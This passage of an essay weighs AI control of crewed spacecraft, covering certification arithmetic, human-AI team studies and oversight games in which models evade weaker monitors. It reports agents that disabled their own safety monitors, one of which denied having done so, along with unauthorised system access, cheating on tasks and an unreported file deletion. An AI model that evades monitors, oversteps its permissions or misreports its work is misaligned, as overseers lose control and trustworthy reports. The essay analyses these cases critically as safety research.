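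The complaint about mistakes has more support. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. That is worrying for a ship AI that has to judge a docking target or a damaged hull from camera images, though it could take pressures and temperatures directly from the sensors.

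METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, far below what a ship needs. If a model fails at a steady rate as it works, its chance of finishing a task of $t$ hours without failing is $0.5^{t/27}$, which reaches 99% only for tasks shorter than about 23 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the model would be 99% reliable on 27-hour tasks in about 22 months. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the calculation suggests that a large gap in reliability today could close well before a crew leaves for Mars.

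AstroForge, an American firm that hopes to mine asteroids, plans a mission in 2027 that would operate without commands from the ground. The company lost contact with its previous probe, Odin, soon after launch in February 2025, so a craft that could carry on alone has an appeal. AstroForge would set the mission's aims before launch but would not approve individual actions. It would still be wise to keep a command link for emergencies, because a craft that misjudges its situation may not detect that it needs help. The craft would carry no crew, so the main risk is to AstroForge's own money. A success would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show that the software is reliable, because software that fails on half of such missions would still have an even chance of succeeding on this one.

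### How many flights would prove it?

NASA required its commercial crew capsules to have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission to the station. Suppose it asked the same of a ship AI and wanted proof from flights alone. If the chance of losing the crew on each flight is $p$, the chance of $n$ flights in a row without a loss is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1 in 270, NASA would need enough flights that a ship with exactly that risk would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

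$$\left(1-\frac{1}{270}\right)^n \le 0.05$$

This gives $n = 808$, or about 810 by the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the risk. That is six times as many flights as the Shuttle made in 30 years. Flying that many at Crew Dragon's pace of about two a year would take four centuries. A single loss would raise the total to about 1,280.

The test would also fail many AIs that were good enough. An AI with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, nearly four times better than NASA's limit, would have only a 45% chance of completing 808 flights without a loss. The AI would have to stay the same throughout the test, too. At METR's current rate, models' time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so after two flights the operators would already want to replace the model they were testing. The old model's flights would provide some evidence about the new one, but the operators couldn't simply add them to the new model's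 total.

For the capsules, NASA relied on a risk estimate instead of this kind of proof. Engineers calculate the risk from tests and from data on how often parts fail, such as valves that stick or parachutes that don't open properly. Before Dragon's first crewed flight, they put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 276. They have no comparable figure for how often an AI misjudges a fault that nobody has seen before.

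Simulation can supply huge numbers of flights. An AI could fly a million simulated voyages, and if it lost none, its risk from the events in the simulator would very probably be below 3 in a million. But the total risk has two parts:

$$p = p_{\text{simulated}} + p_{\text{missing}}$$

The second part covers everything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. The million simulated voyages don't measure it, so proof from flights alone would still take about 808 real ones.

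Remote Agent's freeze on Deep Space 1 shows how large the missing part can be. The bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, so by the same arithmetic the team could have been 95% confident that it would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs like those, yet it appeared on the program's first flight. ASTREA's trials are a milder example, since a model that had helped in the laboratory seemed to do harm in orbit until Mousist changed its schedule.

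Simulation is much better at finding a bad AI than at certifying a good one, because losing one simulated ship can reveal a dangerous flaw. Engineers can reduce what simulation misses by causing faults in real hardware, as Di and colleagues did, and by replaying old incidents whose causes were unknown at the time. On real missions, the AI could run without controlling the ship while engineers compared its proposed actions with the crew's and its predictions with what happened. Uncrewed flights would then test it with full control. None of this produces a precise figure of 1 in 270, and someone would still have to judge whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable.

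Comparing an AI with a human crew needs far less evidence. No crew has flown to Mars, so nobody has shown that people would meet the 1 in 270 limit there either. Suppose a crew with a 40-minute round-trip delay solves 90% of a set of unfamiliar faults and an AI solves 97%. Testing each on about 190 faults would usually be enough to show that the AI was better. The simulator's errors would also partly cancel out, as long as they did not favour one side. Engineers could therefore learn that an AI handles faults better than a crew long before they could prove that either was safe. The result would apply to a voyage only if the AI behaved in flight as it had in the tests, and some recent agents have exceeded their instructions.

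## How strong AI has treated human limits, 2024–2026

Most plans for a ship AI have it recommend an action and leave the final decision to a person. Researchers have tested that arrangement many times on Earth with far weaker AI, and it has often produced worse decisions than the AI made alone.

### What a person adds to a better AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. The experiments used different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted all 370 comparisons to Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

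| How people and AI together compared with... | Average $g$ |
|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 |
| whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| whichever was better alone, in tasks where people were better | +0.46 |
| whichever was better alone, in tasks where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| whichever was better alone, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| whichever was better alone, when creating something | +0.19 |

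An AI adviser would therefore probably help a crew. But where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of −0.54 means the average human-AI result was below about 70% of the AI's own results.

In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. They cite two tasks at which AI was 73% accurate. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which was still lower than the AI's score alone. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for NASA's plan to have fault software explain its output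 to the crew.

As in the off-switch game, a captain's review helps only if she makes few enough mistakes herself. If the ship AI is right 97% of the time and she catches half its errors, she must refuse fewer than one in 65 of its good decisions, or her review will reduce the number of correct ones. That limit assumes all mistakes are equally harmful. If letting a bad repair through does 20 times as much harm as holding up a good one, she can refuse up to three in ten good repairs and still do more good than harm. Her approval is therefore most useful for actions that can wait but can't be undone, such as venting a fuel tank. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth including a person just to prevent rare, very harmful errors.

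The gain in creative tasks could be chance, but the difference between creative tasks and choices was too large to be chance. A crew might add more by working out a repair procedure with the AI than by approving a finished one. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance, as Apollo's P66 landing program did. Their average gain was 0.22, which could also be chance, so this promising approach remains mostly untested.

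The experiments also varied widely, and they ended before language models could work alone for hours. As AI improves, it will presumably do better alone on more tasks, and on such tasks in the experiments, giving a person the final say lowered average performance.

### Overseers weaker than the system they watch

A captain who cannot judge the ship AI might have a second AI do it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well language models can oversee stronger ones. They set up games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to get around it, and gave each model an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

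$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and general ability does not help equally in every game. Engels and colleagues model a player's skill as flat until the player is able enough to play at all, then rising linearly with general ability, then flat again once extra ability no longer helps. Two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, even if one is much more intelligent. Some jobs on a ship have a similar ceiling. For example, a simple program can check whether a burn exceeds the fuel limit about as well as any superintelligence could.

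They tested four games and fitted a line to the results of each. From these they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
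| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. A more useful result from Debate is that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini, which hides a fault in code, more than the Guard, which looks for it. This was mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

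Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in steps, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed. The table applies their formula to a ship AI 800 points above the first checker, assuming that skill at the task rises point for point with general ability:

| Steps | Task that favours the overseer by 400 points | Task that favours neither side |
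|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain of checkers helps only where checking is easier than cheating, and even then the chain soon grows too long. So designers would do better to make the ship AI's work easy to check than to add more checkers. For instance, they could require a proof with each engine burn.

Repeated risks add up over a long voyage. If people can permanently lose control with probability $p_c$ at intervals of $\tau$, their chance of still having it after time $t$ is

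$$P(t) = (1-p_c)^{t/\tau}$$

Suppose each new version of the ship AI has a 1% chance of getting past the crew's checks and locking them out for good. If a new version arrives every month, the crew has a 70% chance of keeping control through a three-year mission and almost no chance of keeping it for a century. If one arrives every five years, the chance of keeping control for a century is 82%. Fewer updates would also leave flaws in place longer, so a crew would need a way to fix small faults without replacing the whole AI.

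All the Guards in these games were language models, so the results do not directly measure how well people would do in that role. Engels and colleagues had also told the Houdinis to act as adversaries. A ship AI that was not trying to escape should be much easier to oversee, and the behaviour of recent agents gives some idea of how likely such an AI is.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

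Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in the July incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

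Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. A crew could likewise take away a ship AI's control of the hatches, but it could take away control of the thrusters only if something else could fly the ship.

OpenAI's cases, also from October, concern oversight more directly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents doing routine coding work. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to silence automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor to make a program match an example, then told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed weakening them. A ship's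 AI could make the first agent's mistake by muting the pressure alarm after a captain asked it not to disturb the crew overnight.

OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard without aiming to escape oversight. There is a decent case for that view, since the agents were doing jobs people had given them and weakening the monitor had some connection to the job in each case. Anthropic gave a similar account of its earlier security incidents. It called the models' actions misaligned, but said that the models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, did not conceal what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop the task. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a project that has gathered 3,607 user complaints, lists overeagerness as the largest category, at 43%, in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Nobody has verified those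 complaints, though, and a vaguer category called "other misalignment" is almost as large.

The false denial fits this explanation less well, because lying about the monitor did not help finish the program. The denial may have been a careless summary of the work, but it would mislead a crew either way. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still trying to find out whether its models were overzealous or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

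Anthropic has also published simulated cases in which models disobeyed a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model. Researchers designed those situations to provoke such behaviour, so they show that it is possible but not how common it is. On present evidence, over-persistence seems more likely to explain most of the deployed agents' behaviour. It is also easier to fix, because an overeager agent should respond to clearer limits, while one that wanted to avoid monitoring would look for gaps in them.

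Clearer limits only partly prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of security tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest orders cut cheating from 33% of attempts to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 cheated, and most would not admit it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, gives cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% and includes the institute's caution that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

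### How much the models differ

The security company Gray Swan measured cheating on more ordinary work in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026 and includes results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

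The table shows some of the rates, including several from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column is the number of times a ship AI would cheat on a three-year voyage if it did one such task a day and cheated as often as in the tests.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cases in three years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 9 |
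| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 88 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% | 204 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 557 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | 688 |

Nine cases in three years might be tolerable if all were deleted files, but one could be a skipped check on a docking seal. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, raises the worry that such habits carry over to higher stakes. Anthropic's research from August 2026 gives this worry some support, since InternetUA reports that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

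The spread in cheating rates is also encouraging. One of the most capable public models had the lowest rate, which suggests that greater ability does not inevitably lead to cheating. The UK institute thought that cheating depended heavily on how developers train a model. A space agency could therefore make a low rate a condition of buying a ship AI, as long as it used private tests that developers could not train for. The agency would still need checks in flight, because a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual.

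### Refusing a model before launch

Developers have their greatest power over a model before anyone depends on it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, in The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous model about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

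These two faults would be the hardest for a crew to live with, because the first undermines their knowledge of the ship and the second undermines their power to approve what it does. An agency choosing only by performance would have preferred the new model.

The refusal was commercially painful but practical. Customers kept using the older models, and within two months OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Waiting would be harder for a Mars mission, because good launch opportunities come about every 26 months. If the ship's AI failed its tests a few weeks before departure, managers would have to delay the mission by two years, fly with an older AI or accept the fault. They would be under less pressure to accept the fault if an older AI had already passed the same tests and was ready to fly.

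Nobody can shelve the AI running a ship once the ship has left. The closest equivalent is refusing an update. Earth could send an improved model, and the crew could run it on spare computers for some weeks, with no control over anything. They would compare its proposals with those of the AI in charge, and delete it if it hid its actions or overstepped its permissions. This gives the crew a real power to refuse updates, which signal delay hardly affects.

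A fault in the AI already in charge is harder to deal with. The crew would need an earlier version that could run the ship by itself, and enough computing power to start it before stopping the current one. Copies weigh almost nothing, so a ship could carry several. Sending a copy from Earth is possible but slow. One terabyte of files would take more than nine days to transfer over a radio link of 10 megabits a second. Meanwhile, the crew could take away any of the AI's tools that the ship could do without.

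The earlier version would also lack what the current one had learned on the voyage, such as which pump runs hot. If the crew gave it the current AI's notes, a faulty AI could mislead its replacement. A plain record of sensor readings and repairs, kept by separate software, would be safer. Someone would also need the authority to order the switch. A captain would be deciding about the system that kept her crew alive, unlike the people at OpenAI who refused the model, whose lives did not depend on it. Managers should therefore agree before launch on which test results would require a switch.

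### Losing authority without a takeover

None of these precautions would help a crew that had stopped using its powers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society this way, without any AI seizing it. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions can function without people and have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may look sensible, and the process requires neither a sudden advance in AI nor a hostile AI. People who lose influence in one part of society also find it harder to defend their influence in others. Those with less money, for example, have less say in politics.

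*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument, and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because a society in which millions of people were losing income and power might well stop building AI, by choice or because its economy was in trouble. People with obedient AI advisers could also ask them to protect human influence, if they noticed in time that they were losing it.

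On a ship, unlike in a society, the argument does not need continuing progress, because a strong ship AI would already be better than the crew at launch. But a ship lacks one of the main pressures on Earth, where a company that refuses to use AI may lose its business to one that does. No rival ship will overtake a crew that spends an extra hour making its own decisions. The ship also needs its crew as long as they do the repairs. If robots took over the repairs, the crew would lose the practical power to refuse work and most of their contact with the equipment.

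Suppose the ship AI makes three important recommendations a day on a three-year voyage, about 3,300 in all, and one in a hundred is wrong. A captain who checks every one and catches half the errors will find about 16, or one every ten weeks, which is often enough to keep her alert. But each check takes an hour, so after a while she checks only one recommendation in ten. Now she will find an error about once every two years, even if her skill has not faded. She may reasonably conclude that the AI has improved and stop checking, although it makes as many errors as before and her checks were her main evidence of them.

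A captain who always accepts her AI's advice looks the same from outside as one whose AI is never wrong, since both logs show only approvals. She keeps all her legal authority, and every switch still works. Accepting the advice every time is harmless for jobs such as calculating the length of a burn, where people have long trusted calculators in the same way. But she loses authority in practice if she also defers on how much risk to take or whether to turn back. Those decisions depend on what the crew wants, so the AI would effectively be setting the ship's aims.

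One way to avoid this is to ask the captain for fewer decisions. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that AI agents make the many small changes in a software project, while accountable people make the final call on anything that alters an earlier decision or an agreement between parts of the system. On a ship, the captain would set the fuel reserve, the acceptable risk and the route, and the AI would need her consent only to change one of them, so she would have time to think about each request. But somebody has to notice when small adjustments add up to a change of plan, and if the AI does that job, it controls which changes she hears about. A simple program that tracked fuel, spare parts and distance from the agreed route could alert her independently of the AI.

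The crew could also practise disagreeing. For the decisions she keeps, the captain could write down her own choice before seeing the AI's and then discuss any difference. Separate software could occasionally plant a mistake in a recommendation, record whether anyone caught it, and block the action if nobody did. If the crew began catching fewer of these mistakes, they would learn that their approval was becoming a formality while they still had time to retrain. Such tests would cover only the kinds of mistake their designers had thought of. Practice would still be especially valuable on a starship whose crew had been born aboard, because people who had never seen anyone refuse the AI's advice would have little idea when or how to do it.
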